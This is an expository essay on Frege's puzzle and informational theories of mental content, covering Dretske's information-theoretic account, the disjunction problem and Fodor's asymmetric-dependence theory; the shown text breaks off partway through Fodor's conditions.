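# Informational semantics and Frege's puzzle: Fodor's attempt to ground mental content in causal relations

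## Frege's puzzle and the terms of the debate

Frege's puzzle is a problem about meaning that the German logician Gottlob Frege set out in his 1892 paper "On Sense and Reference". The usual example uses two old names for the planet Venus, "Hesperus" for the Evening Star and "Phosphorus" for the Morning Star. "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, but "Hesperus is Phosphorus" was a discovery, one that a course text on MIT OpenCourseWare counts among the earliest in astronomy. Since both names refer to the same planet, it is hard to see what anyone learned.

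The puzzle is a problem for informational semantics, the view that a mental state has its content (what it represents, such as that Venus is bright) because of lawful or statistical relations between states of that kind and the world. Roughly, thoughts about Venus are about Venus because Venus reliably causes them. Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor gave the view its best-known forms in the 1980s. Suppose an astronomer does not know that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Venus causes both the thoughts he would express with "Hesperus" and those he would express with "Phosphorus". If that relation fixes the whole of their content, then he expresses the same belief with "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright". But he may believe that Hesperus is bright and doubt that Phosphorus is, without being confused or stupid.

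### The argument of 1892

For sentences, Frege's argument comes to this:

1. "Hesperus is Hesperus" and "Hesperus is Phosphorus" differ in cognitive value: someone who understands both can accept one and doubt the other.
2. The sentences have the same structure, and differ only in having "Phosphorus" in one place where the other has "Hesperus".
3. The two names refer to the same thing.
4. What a sentence expresses depends only on its structure and on what each word contributes.
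5. Sentences that express the same thing have the same cognitive value.
6. So a name contributes something besides the thing it refers to.

If a name's meaning were only its referent, two names for the same thing would have the same meaning. Sentences that differed only in which of the two names they used would then express the same thing, and nobody who understood both sentences could find one trivial and the other informative.

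Frege had an earlier answer. In his *Begriffsschrift* of 1879 he read an identity as a statement about two signs, to the effect that they have the same "conceptual content". What the astronomers learned would then be that two signs share a content. Rodrigues (2024), in *Frege on the reference of sentences*, argues that this notion of content could not hold together, because Frege had explained it in two incompatible ways. For whole sentences, sameness of content meant that the same conclusions follow from them. For names and descriptions, it meant picking out the same object. Compare "The author of the *Nicomachean Ethics* is Greek" with "The tutor of Alexander the Great is Greek". Both descriptions pick out Aristotle, so if content is a matter of the object, the sentences agree in content. Different conclusions follow from them, though, so if content is a matter of inference, they do not.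 The puzzle sits exactly on this gap between what a thought is about and what a thinker can do with it. (Frege himself, as Rodrigues stresses, wanted a formal language for mathematics and had no great interest in ordinary speech. It was later philosophers who turned his puzzle into a test for theories of the mind.)

One can also run the argument on thoughts directly, with no mention of words:

1. A rational person can, at one and the same time, accept the thought that Hesperus is a planet and reject the thought that Phosphorus is a planet.
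2. If a rational person can accept one thought and reject another at the same time, the thoughts differ.
3. These two thoughts ascribe the same property to the same object.
4. So thoughts can differ although they agree in everything they are about.

The argument depends mostly on the principle in the second line, which philosophers often call Frege's criterion of difference. The idea is that a rational person who has one thought clearly before her mind cannot take opposite attitudes to it at the same time, so if she does take opposite attitudes, there must be two thoughts. Both of the principle's qualifications are needed, because someone muddled might accept and reject a single thought, and someone who changes her mind might accept on Tuesday the same thought she rejected on Monday.

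A 1979 case of Saul Kripke's shows that the version about thoughts is the more basic one. Peter hears a pianist called Paderewski and decides that Paderewski has musical talent. Later he sees a politician called Paderewski and, believing that no politician has musical talent, decides that this man has none. They are the same man, a pianist who became prime minister of Poland. Peter is in the same position as the astronomer, but only one name is involved, so a difference between two words cannot explain his confusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* describes a Fregean diagnosis on which Peter has two mental entries for "Paderewski", much as most people have separate entries for Socrates the philosopher and Socrates the Brazilian footballer. Peter's two entries, however, are for the same man.

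### Three questions under one name

Philosophers have used the phrase "Frege's puzzle" for three different questions, and answering one does not necessarily answer the others. The first is why an identity statement can be informative. The second is why we cannot always swap names for the same thing in reports of what people believe. The third is why people whose beliefs concern the same thing can act so differently.

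The puzzle about Hesperus and Phosphorus is about informativeness, or what someone comes to know by discovering that Hesperus is Phosphorus. It arises even for an astronomer who never tells anybody what he thinks.

The question about belief reports is partly a question about English. The standard example treats the Superman stories as fact. Lois Lane believes that Superman is strong, and Superman is Clark Kent. It seems not to follow that Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong, although swapping the names is harmless in "Superman is strong". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* explains why. Lois understands and sincerely accepts both "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is not strong". By a principle that Kripke called Disquotation, anyone who understands and sincerely accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. So Lois believes that Superman is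 strong and that Clark Kent is not. If one could swap the names in belief reports, she would also believe that Clark Kent is strong, and would thus believe a proposition and its negation. That would make her irrational, and she plainly isn't. Her not knowing that Superman is Clark Kent explains why she does not draw the conclusion herself, but not how a rule of logic could lead anyone else from truths about her to a falsehood.

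People's reluctance to swap names in belief reports is weaker evidence about belief itself, as opposed to talk about belief, than it may seem. Jennifer Saul pointed out in 1997 that people also resist swapping names in sentences that don't mention anyone's state of mind. "Clark Kent went into the phone booth and Superman came out" sounds fine, but "Superman went into the phone booth and Superman came out" does not, even though both names refer to one man. If some fact about conversation explains the reluctance here, the same might be true of reports about Lois's beliefs. In *Intuition and the Substitution Argument*, Heck responds by separating the attribution of beliefs from the nature of belief. One can argue first that the belief that Superman is allergic to kryptonite is different from the belief that Clark is, and then turn to the reports. The argument then no longer depends on how a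 sentence sounds. This order seems right, because a theory of mental content is about what Lois has in her head, and it could be true whatever the grammar of "believes" turns out to be.

That leaves behaviour, which people explain by citing beliefs and desires. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Mary walks to the refrigerator because she wants orange juice and believes that there is some in it. Superman's enemy Lex Luthor knows that Superman is allergic to kryptonite and often tries to expose him to it, but he never hides any in Clark's desk. The natural explanation, Heck observes, is that he does not know that Clark is allergic to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a sharper version of the case. Luthor believes that he should hide if Superman is nearby. He notices Clark and so comes to believe that Clark is nearby, but he does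 not hide. Nobody would accuse him of a lapse in elementary logic. Yet if believing that Clark is nearby just is believing that Superman is nearby, he seems to have made one, because he believes a conditional and its antecedent but fails to draw the obvious conclusion.

This is the hardest of the three questions for an informational theorist to set aside. Someone who thinks that contents explain actions cannot treat it as a question for linguists, because Luthor would leave the desk alone whether or not anyone reported his beliefs.

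### Sense, and the Russellian alternative

Frege answered that a name has a sense as well as a reference. The sense is the way the name presents its referent, and it determines what the referent is. The sense of "Aristotle" might be something like "the pupil of Plato who tutored Alexander and wrote the *Nicomachean Ethics*", and the name would then refer to whoever fits that description. Senses combine into the thought that a sentence expresses. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" have different senses, so "Hesperus is Phosphorus" expresses a different thought from "Hesperus is Hesperus", and a person can believe one without the other. Frege extended the account to belief reports by supposing that words after "believes" refer to their ordinary senses. In "Lois believes that Superman is strong", "Superman" refers to one way of thinking about the man, and "Clark Kent" would refer to another, which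 is why swapping the names can make a true report false. He took senses to be abstract and thought that two people could grasp the same one.

Much of the later argument over this proposal concerns what a sense could be. Kripke argued in 1972 that senses can't be descriptions. If "the tutor of Alexander" were part of what "Aristotle" means, it would be necessarily true, and knowable without historical evidence, that Aristotle tutored Alexander if he existed. But Aristotle could have died young, and we know only from evidence that he didn't. It is also unclear how different people could share a sense. Many people may believe that Bob Smith will solve an important problem in physics, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they are unlikely to all think of him in the same way. The astronomer's two thoughts may still differ despite these objections, but calling the difference "sense"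 doesn't explain it.

The rival view goes back to Bertrand Russell. In an exchange of letters in 1904, Frege denied that Mont Blanc, with its snowfields, was a part of the thought that Mont Blanc is more than 4,000 metres high. Russell replied that, snowfields and all, the mountain itself was a part of what one asserts. On the Russellian view, then, the objects, properties and relations that a belief is about exhaust its content, and to believe that Hesperus is bright just is to believe that Phosphorus is bright. Nathan Salmon worked the view out in 1986. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his analysis: a person A believes a proposition p when, for some way w of grasping propositions,

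A grasps p by means of w, and BEL(A, p, w).

Here BEL is a three-place relation between a thinker, a proposition and a way of grasping it. Lois grasps a single proposition in two ways and takes it to be true in only one of them, so she does believe that Clark Kent can fly. Salmon says that "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly" sounds false because it suggests that she would agree if someone put it to her in those words. She would not agree, but on his view the sentence only conveys that suggestion, and it can be true even though the suggestion is false.

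Fregeans and Russellians differ less than they appear to. Salmon's ways of grasping a thought explain much of what Frege's senses explain, and a Russellian will need them to explain why Luthor does not hide. The two sides disagree about whether these ways of grasping belong to content. For Frege, the way of thinking is part of what a person believes and also determines which object the belief is about. Salmon denies both claims. A Russellian therefore rejects the criterion of difference as it stands and holds that a rational person can accept and reject the same thought, so long as she grasps it in two ways and cannot tell that she has done so. If something outside content can explain the astronomer's case, then the case does not refute an informational theory that supplies only reference, but the theory's defenders must identify what that something is.

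### Content in a physical world

Informational theories were first meant to explain how thoughts get their content, which is a different problem from Frege's. The percent sign means *percent*, and a red octagon at a crossroads means *stop*, because people have agreed to use them that way. Such content is derived from the thoughts and conventions of the people who use the signs. Thoughts cannot all get their content in this way, since that would require further thoughts to supply it, and so on without end. Public language does not seem to be the original source of content either, because infants seem to think before they can speak and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* adds, animals that could think appear to have evolved before systems of communication did. So at least some mental content must be underived, and a naturalistic theory is meant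 to identify the physical facts that give a state such content.

A naturalistic theory of mental content may not use semantic terms to explain that content. It cannot explain what a thought means by what the thought is about, because aboutness is what needs explaining. This rules out an account like the one Paul Grice gave of linguistic meaning in 1948, on which a speaker means something by an utterance when he intends it to have some effect on an audience by way of their recognising that intention. Grice may be right about speech, but an intention already has content, so his account explains the meaning of utterances by the content of intentions and leaves the content of intentions unexplained. For the same reason, a naturalist cannot simply borrow Frege's senses. Grasping a sense is a mental relation with content of its own, and the naturalist would have to say what physical facts it consists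 in.

Some meaning does not depend on minds. Smoke in an unspoiled forest means fire, and Colleen's spots mean that she has measles. Grice called this natural meaning. It rests on a reliable connection between two states of affairs, which makes it an attractive starting point, and Dretske's theory, the subject of the next section, tries to build on it with the mathematics of information. But natural meaning cannot be false. If there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. Someone who says or thinks that Colleen has measles, however, means that she has measles even if Colleen is perfectly well. Thoughts have non-natural meaning, which allows for error. A naturalistic theory that starts from natural meaning has to explain, in terms of physical relations alone, how thoughts can be mistaken.

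It also needs something in the head to bear the content. For Fodor, this was a mental symbol, a physical item in the brain that plays a part in thinking somewhat as a word does in a sentence. On his account, a belief is a relation between a thinker and a string of such symbols. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the language of thought, each attitude has its own psychological relation. Someone who believes that Venus is bright stands in the belief relation to a mental sentence with that meaning, and someone who hopes that Venus is bright stands in the hoping relation to the same sentence. Thinking is then a causal sequence of mental sentences. The process responds only to their form, as a calculator responds to the form of numerals, but form and content can correspond in such a way that true beliefs tend to lead to further true ones.

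The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* distinguishes the claim that beliefs are relations to symbols of some kind from the claim that these symbols make up a language. The second claim, the language of thought hypothesis, is that simple symbols combine into complex ones by rules, and that the content of the whole depends on the contents of the parts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, Fodor wanted both claims to show that everyday explanation by beliefs and desires has a place in a physical world. He also thought that psychologists' work on vision, concept learning and language already committed them to this view, whether or not they realized it. The view was never the consensus. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, an article for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science,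 list several live alternatives, including the view that perception works with representations more like pictures than sentences.

A mental symbol has both a content and a physical form, and its effects depend on its form. This matters for Frege's puzzle because the astronomer could have two symbols for Venus that differ in form, as the words "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" do. Fodor eventually made this difference central to his reply. But we ordinarily explain why Luthor leaves Clark's desk alone by citing what Luthor believes, without mentioning the shape of anything in his brain.

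An informational theorist might hope to find the difference in the world instead, since evening sightings of the planet cause one symbol and morning sightings cause the other, by different causal routes. But if the evening route becomes part of the content, the symbol may end up meaning an appearance in the western sky rather than the planet, much as a symbol that dogs cause by way of the eye might turn out to mean the image of a dog on the retina. If the routes are left out of the content, both symbols mean just Venus, and the astronomer's two beliefs have the same content. The question is whether causal relations to the world can supply everything that Frege's argument requires, or whether some of it has to come from inside the thinker.

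## 1977–1981: How information is turned into content

Modern causal theories of content began as an alternative to the older idea that a thought or a picture represents whatever it resembles. Dennis Stampe's "Toward a Causal Theory of Linguistic Representation" (1977) did much to start them off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem he raised with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks just as much like Trudy, and it would still be a photograph of Judy if it had come out badly and looked like neither of them. It is a photograph of Judy because she played the right sort of part in causing it.

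In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) gives further reasons to prefer causation to resemblance. Resemblance is symmetrical, so a sitter resembles her portrait, but she does not represent it. Resemblance also cannot single out an individual, whereas the concept *this tiger* represents one tiger, however many others look just like it. Causation can single one out, because if one tiger left a set of prints, another tiger did not. Causation is also part of the physical world if anything is, which matters to someone who wants to explain content in physical terms.

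But not every cause of a thought is what the thought is about. A blow to the head, for example, might make someone think of a dog. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske tried to explain what a thought is about in terms of the information that an effect carries about its causes. Causing something is different from supplying information to it. Suppose you see Jimmy come through the door, but it could have been his twin brother Johnny. According to Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), you have not received the information that it is Jimmy, although Jimmy caused what you saw. Similarly, the photograph of Judy may not carry the information that Judy was there.

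### Amounts of information

Dretske started from the mathematical theory of communication, which Claude Shannon published in 1948 for engineers who had to send messages over noisy lines. The theory measures the information in an event by how improbable the event was. An event with probability p generates

−log₂ p bits.

An event that was certain to happen generates no information, since −log₂ 1 = 0. In *The Informational Turn in Philosophy*, Adams gives the example of ten people applying for a job, nine from inside the company and one from outside. If each has the same chance, choosing the outsider generates about 3.3 bits and choosing an insider only about 0.15.

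In Dretske's best-known example, eight employees must pick one of themselves for an unpleasant task. They draw straws, Herman loses, and they send their employer a memo that reads "Herman was chosen". Herman's chance was one in eight, so his selection generates −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits of information, one for each halving of the possibilities from eight to four to two to one.

In *Epistemology and Information*, Dretske is concerned with how much of this information reaches the employer. If the employees are honest and the messenger is reliable, then given a memo with Herman's name on it, the probability that Herman lost is 1 and the probability for each of the others is 0, so all three bits arrive. If the employees had instead agreed to write "Herman" when either Herman or Barbara lost, the memo would leave two equally likely candidates. That is one bit of uncertainty, which Shannon's theory calls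 equivocation, so only 3 − 1 = 2 bits would arrive. The employer would probably believe that Herman had lost in either case, but he could know it from the memo only if the employees were honest.

The amount of information a signal carries does not determine its content. Barbara's losing would also have generated three bits, so we cannot tell from the number which of the two lost. Adams illustrates this with a case in which a company selects Susan from eight candidates, but someone writes "Tony" on the form by mistake. If all eight names were equally likely to appear on the form, "Tony" also generates three bits, but none of that information is about whom the company selected.

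Shannon had put meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem, and his theory deals mostly with averages over all the messages a channel might carry. Dretske observes that one can average the amounts of information in the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married, but not their contents. He therefore drew less on Shannon's measure of information than on the conditional probabilities behind it, which are the probabilities of conditions at the source given a particular signal.

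### What a signal carries

On Dretske's definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F when both of these hold:

Pr(s is F | r and k) = 1

Pr(s is F | k) < 1

Here s is something at the source, F is a property, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability that there is petrol, given the reading, is 1. The second condition ensures that the signal adds to what the receiver already knew.

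An example from Adams illustrates the role of k. If you know that Dick Cheney is from either Texas or Wyoming, and you learn that he is not from Texas, you also get the information that he is from Wyoming. Someone who does not know that these are the only possibilities gets only the information that he is not from Texas.

Like Grice's natural meaning, information in this sense cannot be false. If the tank is empty, no gauge carries the information that there is petrol in it, whatever the needle shows. Dretske compares false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. Information also does not depend on anyone noticing it. The rings in a tree stump carried information about the tree's age before anybody counted them, so a philosophical naturalist can start from information without assuming minds.

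### Why the probability has to be 1

It would be natural to settle for something less than certainty, such as a probability of 0.9. Dretske refuses, partly because of what would happen to conjunctions. Suppose that a birdwatcher's evidence makes it 0.9 probable that a bird is a wren and, independently, 0.9 probable that it is female. With a threshold of 0.9, she has the information that it is a wren and the information that it is female. The probability that it is a female wren, however, is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so she does not have the information that it is a female wren. (Dretske's own figures are 0.91 for each against a threshold of 0.9, which leads to the same trouble.)

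A lower threshold would also prevent information from travelling along a chain. Dretske accepts what he calls the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Perception needs something like this, because information about a bird has to pass through the light, the eye and a series of nerves before it can affect what anyone thinks. If each state in the chain made the one before it only 0.9 probable, and errors never cancelled out, the probability of the original condition would be 0.81 after two links, about 0.73 after three and less than a half after seven. The information would not get through, even though every link met a threshold of 0.9.

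The remaining reason for requiring a probability of 1 comes from knowledge, which Dretske defines as belief caused or sustained by information. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones without showing you, you cannot know that it is red just from knowing what was in the bag. Similarly, someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of a million tickets cannot know before the draw that he will lose, although he almost certainly will. If information is what it takes to know something, and these probabilities are not enough, it is hard to see what probability below 1 would be.

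An obvious objection is that nothing is that reliable. Springs weaken and wires corrode, so perhaps no gauge ever carries information. Dretske replies that one always calculates these probabilities against a background of stable conditions, which he calls channel conditions. If the spring in a meter is in fact stable, the possibility of its breaking doesn't count. He compares this to calling a refrigerator empty despite the air molecules in it. He admits that what one may treat as stable is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic, and says that our concept of knowledge has the same feature. Even if he is right about knowledge, this feature is harder to accept in a theory of content, because what a thought is about is not supposed to depend on which possibilities somebody decides to ignore.

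### One content out of many

Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. Fodor makes a related point against the view that a thing represents whatever one can find out from it. One can find out about the weather from a barometer and about the barometer from the weather, but the weather doesn't represent the barometer. On Dretske's definition, too, two states can each carry information about the other. Dretske therefore needs a further account of which information-carrying states are thoughts, and of which information gives them their content.

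The second matter is pressing because a belief normally has one content, while a signal carries many pieces of information at once. Any signal that carries the information that something is square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, a parallelogram and not a circle. If the sound in your ears carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound also carries the information that someone is pressing the button. Dretske says that in such cases one piece of information is nested in the other.

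Dretske chooses among them by looking at how a state encodes the information it carries. A photograph of an apple in a bowl carries the information that there is an apple, but only along with information about its colour, its size and whatever is next to it. The sentence "That is an apple" carries the information without the rest. Dretske calls the photograph's coding of this information analog and the sentence's digital. In Fodor's summary, a state codes a piece of information about an object digitally just when it carries no more specific information about that object. So if the most specific information a state carries about an object is that it is square, the state's content is *square* and not *rectangle*, which is nested in *square*.

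Dretske held that perception supplies information in analog form, and that thinking begins when a cognitive system picks out one piece of it and discards the rest. If you see twenty-eight people at a glance, with no time to count them, your experience contains the information that there are twenty-eight, but you may not come to believe it. Learning a concept is learning to extract such a piece of information consistently. A child learning what birds are sees birds that differ in shape, colour and behaviour, and other people correct her mistakes, until one type of state in her brain responds to all these birds. The content of that state is the information it developed to carry during learning, even if an aeroplane later triggers it.

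Some nested information is hard to exclude. All water contains oxygen, so whenever the child gets the information that something is water, she also gets the information that it contains oxygen. To exclude the information about oxygen, Dretske asks which properties of the signal cause her response. One can test her with rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. If she does not respond to them, she has not become sensitive to the presence of oxygen.

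He applies the same idea more generally to information as a cause. Suppose a friend has agreed to announce himself with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. If that pattern makes you believe he has arrived, we can say that the information caused your belief, because the pattern is what carries the information. The knocks may also scare away a fly, but any knocks as loud would have done so, so the information did not cause the fly to leave.

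### Two names and one piece of information

The test with rust works because some things contain oxygen but are not water. No such test can separate Hesperus from Phosphorus, the pair in Frege's puzzle, because nothing could be one without being the other. Kripke argued that a true identity between two such names is necessarily true. Both names refer to Venus even when we use them to talk about how things might have been, and Venus could not have failed to be Venus. On Kripke's view, someone who seems to imagine Hesperus and Phosphorus as two planets is imagining a different situation, in which some body other than Venus shone in the morning sky.

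Together with Dretske's definition, this is enough to produce the puzzle:

1. Necessarily, Hesperus is F if and only if Phosphorus is F.
2. If two conditions hold in exactly the same possible circumstances, they have the same objective probability, whatever else one takes as given.
3. So a signal that raises the probability that Hesperus is F to 1, from something less, also raises the probability that Phosphorus is F to 1 from the same starting point.
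4. So a signal carries the information that Hesperus is F if and only if it carries the information that Phosphorus is F.
5. So if the information that thoughts carry fixes their content, the thought that Hesperus is F and the thought that Phosphorus is F have the same content.

Choosing the most specific piece of information does not help, because each of these two is nested in the other, so neither is more specific. The signals that reach an astronomer in the evening do differ somewhat from those that reach him in the morning. The evening signals may carry the information that the sun has recently set. But digital coding has to remove this information to produce a thought about the planet, just as it removes the colour of the apple. The step by which Dretske gives each thought a single content therefore also removes the difference between the astronomer's two thoughts.

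The receiver's background knowledge, k, does not recover the difference. Jaeger (2004) describes the information that a signal carries as relative to a subject, which might suggest that, because the astronomer does not know that Hesperus is Phosphorus, the probability for him that Phosphorus is bright stays below 1 even when he sees Hesperus shining. But background knowledge affects information by ruling out possibilities, as knowing that Cheney is from Texas or Wyoming rules out Ohio. The astronomer's ignorance does not create a possibility in which Hesperus is bright and Phosphorus isn't. Changing k can change what a signal carries, but for any given k the two probabilities remain equal. Dretske also holds that one can eliminate k by applying the definition again to the signals that gave the receiver his knowledge, and the fourth line of the argument applies to those signals too.

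If Hesperus is necessarily Phosphorus, the probability that it is Phosphorus is already 1 before any signal arrives, so the second condition in the definition fails. No signal can then carry the information that Hesperus is Phosphorus, and what looked like a major discovery in astronomy amounts to 0 bits. A defender could say that the astronomers really learned that a single planet appears at both times of day, which might have been false and which their observations could support. That is a reasonable account of the discovery, but the two beliefs about brightness still have the same content. Dretske limited his analysis of knowledge to what people can perceive about contingent matters, so he was not committed to denying that the astronomers knew the identity, but he had not explained how they knew it.

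Dretske argues that information is fine-grained in some of the ways that belief is. The information that a man is my cousin, he says, differs from the information that he is Susan's husband, even if my cousin is Susan's husband. He is right about this example. Suppose that all the spheres in some area happen to be plastic. A brain state that depends on shape can carry the information that a thing is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic, because a wooden sphere would have produced the same state. Among the actual spheres, the probability of plastic given that state would be 1, but the probabilities in Dretske's definition of information have to rest on laws. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, quotes Dretske's 1981 book to the effect that even a perfect correlation does not transmit information if it is a coincidence.

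So Dretske's definition distinguishes between properties that only happen to belong to the same things, and between many descriptions of the same object. The author of the *Nicomachean Ethics* might not have been the tutor of Alexander, so a signal could carry the information that the author was Greek without carrying the information that the tutor was. If "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" were short for descriptions like these, Dretske would have an answer to Frege's puzzle. But Kripke argued that names are not short for descriptions, and if he is right, Dretske cannot use this answer.

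Like names, properties linked by a law of nature are a hard case for the definition, which does not distinguish between them, and informational theorists have needed separate devices to deal with them. The problem is strictest for identities between kinds. Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, cites Fodor's view that one can have the concept WATER without having the concept H2O, although water is necessarily H2O. Jacob states Dretske's theory as the claim that a mental symbol carries information about a property if it is a law that instances of the property cause the symbol. This formulation does not solve the problem, because if water is H2O, a law by which water causes a symbol is also a law by which H2O causes it.

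### When a signal only changes the probability

Someone might blame this result on the requirement of a probability of 1, which many people found too strict anyway. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary in the same 1983 journal issue as Dretske's summary of his book, thought the requirement made Dretske's account unrealistic. A lawyer's office may have information about where the lawyer is on holiday without knowing exactly where he is. No particle detector is perfectly efficient, but it would be absurd to conclude that an experiment using one conveys no information.

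Suppes was also unpersuaded by the arguments from conjunctions and chains. He says that conclusions drawn from evidence ordinarily become less certain as they depend on more uncertain premises, and that information does decay as it passes from one person to another. He seems to be right about how people use the word "information", in science and outside it. The bag and lottery cases still suggest that partial information is not enough for knowledge, but a theory of content may not need a condition that strong.

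Many later accounts drop it. Brian Skyrms's 2010 book *Signals* is about how signals can come to carry information among animals, and among much simpler senders and receivers, without any prior agreement about what they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such work applies tools from theories of mental content to things like the alarm calls of vervet monkeys without deriving the content of the calls from the content of the monkeys' mental states. For Skyrms, a signal carries information about a state of the world whenever it changes the probability of that state, whether up or down. The amount is

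log₂ [Pr(state | signal) / Pr(state)].

The content of the signal is the whole list of these amounts, one for each possible state.

Suppose that the probability that Hesperus is bright tonight is 0.5, and that a light meter reading raises it to 0.8. The amount of information in favour of its being bright is log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits. The probability that it is not bright falls from 0.5 to 0.2, which gives log₂(0.2/0.5), or about −1.32 bits. The content of the reading for Hesperus is therefore the pair 0.68 and −1.32. Phosphorus is the same planet, so the probability that it is bright also rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the content is the same pair. Other probabilities would give other amounts, but the amounts would always be the same for both names, because the two probabilities in the second line of the derivation are equal whether or not they reach 1.

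The two calculations would give different results if the probabilities measured the astronomer's confidence. The reading might raise his confidence that Hesperus is bright from 0.5 to 0.8 and leave his confidence that Phosphorus is bright at 0.5. These probabilities describe his state of mind well and reflect the difference that Frege noticed. But being 0.8 confident that Hesperus is bright already involves having a thought with content, so an informational theory that used these probabilities to explain what thoughts are about would be circular.

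## 1984–1999: How a causal theory allows for error

Someone who sees a fox at dusk may take it for a dog. A theory of content has to allow that the thought is about dogs and is false. Information in Dretske's sense cannot be false, so Dretske relied on a period of learning to make room for mistakes. In 1984 Fodor argued that this does not work, and that causal theories in general have trouble explaining how a thought can be false, which philosophers call the disjunction problem.

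Let D be a mental symbol that ought to mean *dog*. Dogs cause D, and so do foxes at dusk. When a fox causes D, we would like to say the thinker has made a mistake. But if a symbol means whatever it correlates with best, D means *dog or fox at dusk*, which correlates with D better than *dog* does because it covers all the cases. A thinker who applies D to a fox at dusk is then right. The same reasoning works for any other cause of D, so every apparent mistake becomes a true thought with a more complicated content, and error is impossible.

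Dretske himself seems to have accepted the principle behind this argument, that what a symbol means depends on what would cause it as well as on what has caused it. Fodor cites his discussion of XYZ, an imaginary liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Suppose a planet has both liquids, and someone there learns her concept of water from samples of XYZ alone. According to Dretske, when she believes that something is water, she believes that it is either H2O or XYZ, because H2O would have had the same effect on her if she had come across it.

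Something other than a dog can cause D even when the thinker has made no mistake. Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* gives a similar example, in which musing about horses may lead someone to muse about cows. No cow has caused the second thought, but the thinker has not gone wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds LSD, a microelectrode in the brain and the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", any of which might make someone think of a dog. According to *Fodor*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, Fodor uses the word "robustness" for this feature of meaning, that a symbol can mean *cow* even when something other than a cow causes it. A causal theory therefore has to distinguish the causes that fix a symbol's content from its other causes, without relying on what the symbol means.

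### Normal conditions

Stampe suggested in 1977 that only the causes that operate in normal conditions determine what a representation means. One of his examples was tree rings. A tree normally adds one ring a year, so the number of rings in a stump represents the tree's age. If the tree added no ring in a year of drought, the rings misrepresent its age. In the same way, D might mean *dog* because only dogs cause it in good light, at a reasonable distance and with nothing in the way.

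Fodor asked why some conditions count as part of what a thing represents and others only as background. The height of a thermometer's column depends on the air temperature, given a vacuum in the tube. We say that the column represents the temperature, and misrepresents it if the vacuum fails, because we know what thermometers are for. A coin in someone's pocket isn't for measuring anything. Its diameter varies with the air temperature if the person's body temperature stays the same, and with body temperature if the air temperature stays the same. There seems to be no reason to say that the coin represents one of these while the other is a background condition. If people's purposes have to settle what a thing represents, the theory explains content by appeal to states that already have it.

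Even if D means *dog* in good light, it might mean *dog or fox* in bad light. We can count the thought about the fox as false only if we assume that D keeps its good-light meaning in bad light, and nothing in the theory supports that assumption. The appeal to normal conditions also does not exclude the question about Fido, since answering questions and thinking about absent animals are both normal.

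In 1984 Fodor still hoped to rescue the approach by appealing to natural purposes. If the brain's mechanisms have functions, as hearts do, we might be able to say what is normal for them without mentioning anyone's intentions. He accepted that, on this view, any belief someone forms while these mechanisms are working normally must be true. He later gave up the approach. Boghossian quotes him as objecting to the idea that there are circumstances in which a symbol can have only one kind of cause, because people think about cows for all sorts of reasons.

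### Dretske's learning period

On Dretske's account, the mental symbol D acquires the content *dog* while a teacher is training the thinker, and it keeps that content afterward. If a fox later causes the thinker to apply D to it, the resulting belief is false.

Fodor calls this "ingenious but hopeless". There is no moment at which someone stops learning to use a symbol and starts using it in earnest, and it is hard to see how such a vague boundary could separate truth from falsity. The account also applies only to learned symbols, so it would not allow an innate belief to be false. But his main objection is that even perfect training does not make D mean *dog*. Suppose a child meets only dogs during her training, and D occurs every time. At dusk the day after training ends, a fox triggers D. If she had seen that fox just before her training ended, it would have triggered D then too. So she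 had learned to respond to both dogs and foxes at dusk, though she met no foxes during training. By the principle Dretske applied to XYZ, D means *dog or fox at dusk*, and she is right about the fox.

Dretske could reply that the teacher would have corrected her. That may be true, but then the content of D depends on what the teacher would have approved of rather than on how D correlates with things in the world. It also depends on the teacher wanting the child to use D only for dogs. A teacher who wants this already has thoughts about dogs, and the theory has not explained how those thoughts got their content.

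### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor published his own solution in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined it in 1990. He stopped looking for special circumstances and proposed that some things cause a symbol only because other things do. Foxes cause D because they look like dogs and dogs cause D, so if dogs did not cause D, foxes would not either. But dogs' causing D does not depend on foxes' causing it. If the thinker learned to tell foxes from dogs, foxes would stop causing D but dogs would still cause it.

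The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the core of the theory as three conditions. A symbol S means X if:

1. It is a law that Xs cause S.
2. If things of some other kind, Y, also cause S, then their causing S depends on Xs' causing S, and Xs' causing S does not depend on Ys' causing S.
3. The dependence in condition 2 holds at a single time, whatever the history of the two connections.

The laws need not be strict. Hilary Putnam, in *A Theory of Reference*, compares them to a geologist's law that, other things being equal, rocks of one stratum lie below rocks of another. It can be a law that dogs cause the symbol D even though many dogs go unnoticed. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary for a symbol to mean X. A symbol for addition might get its content in some other way, since addition is not the sort of thing that causes anything.

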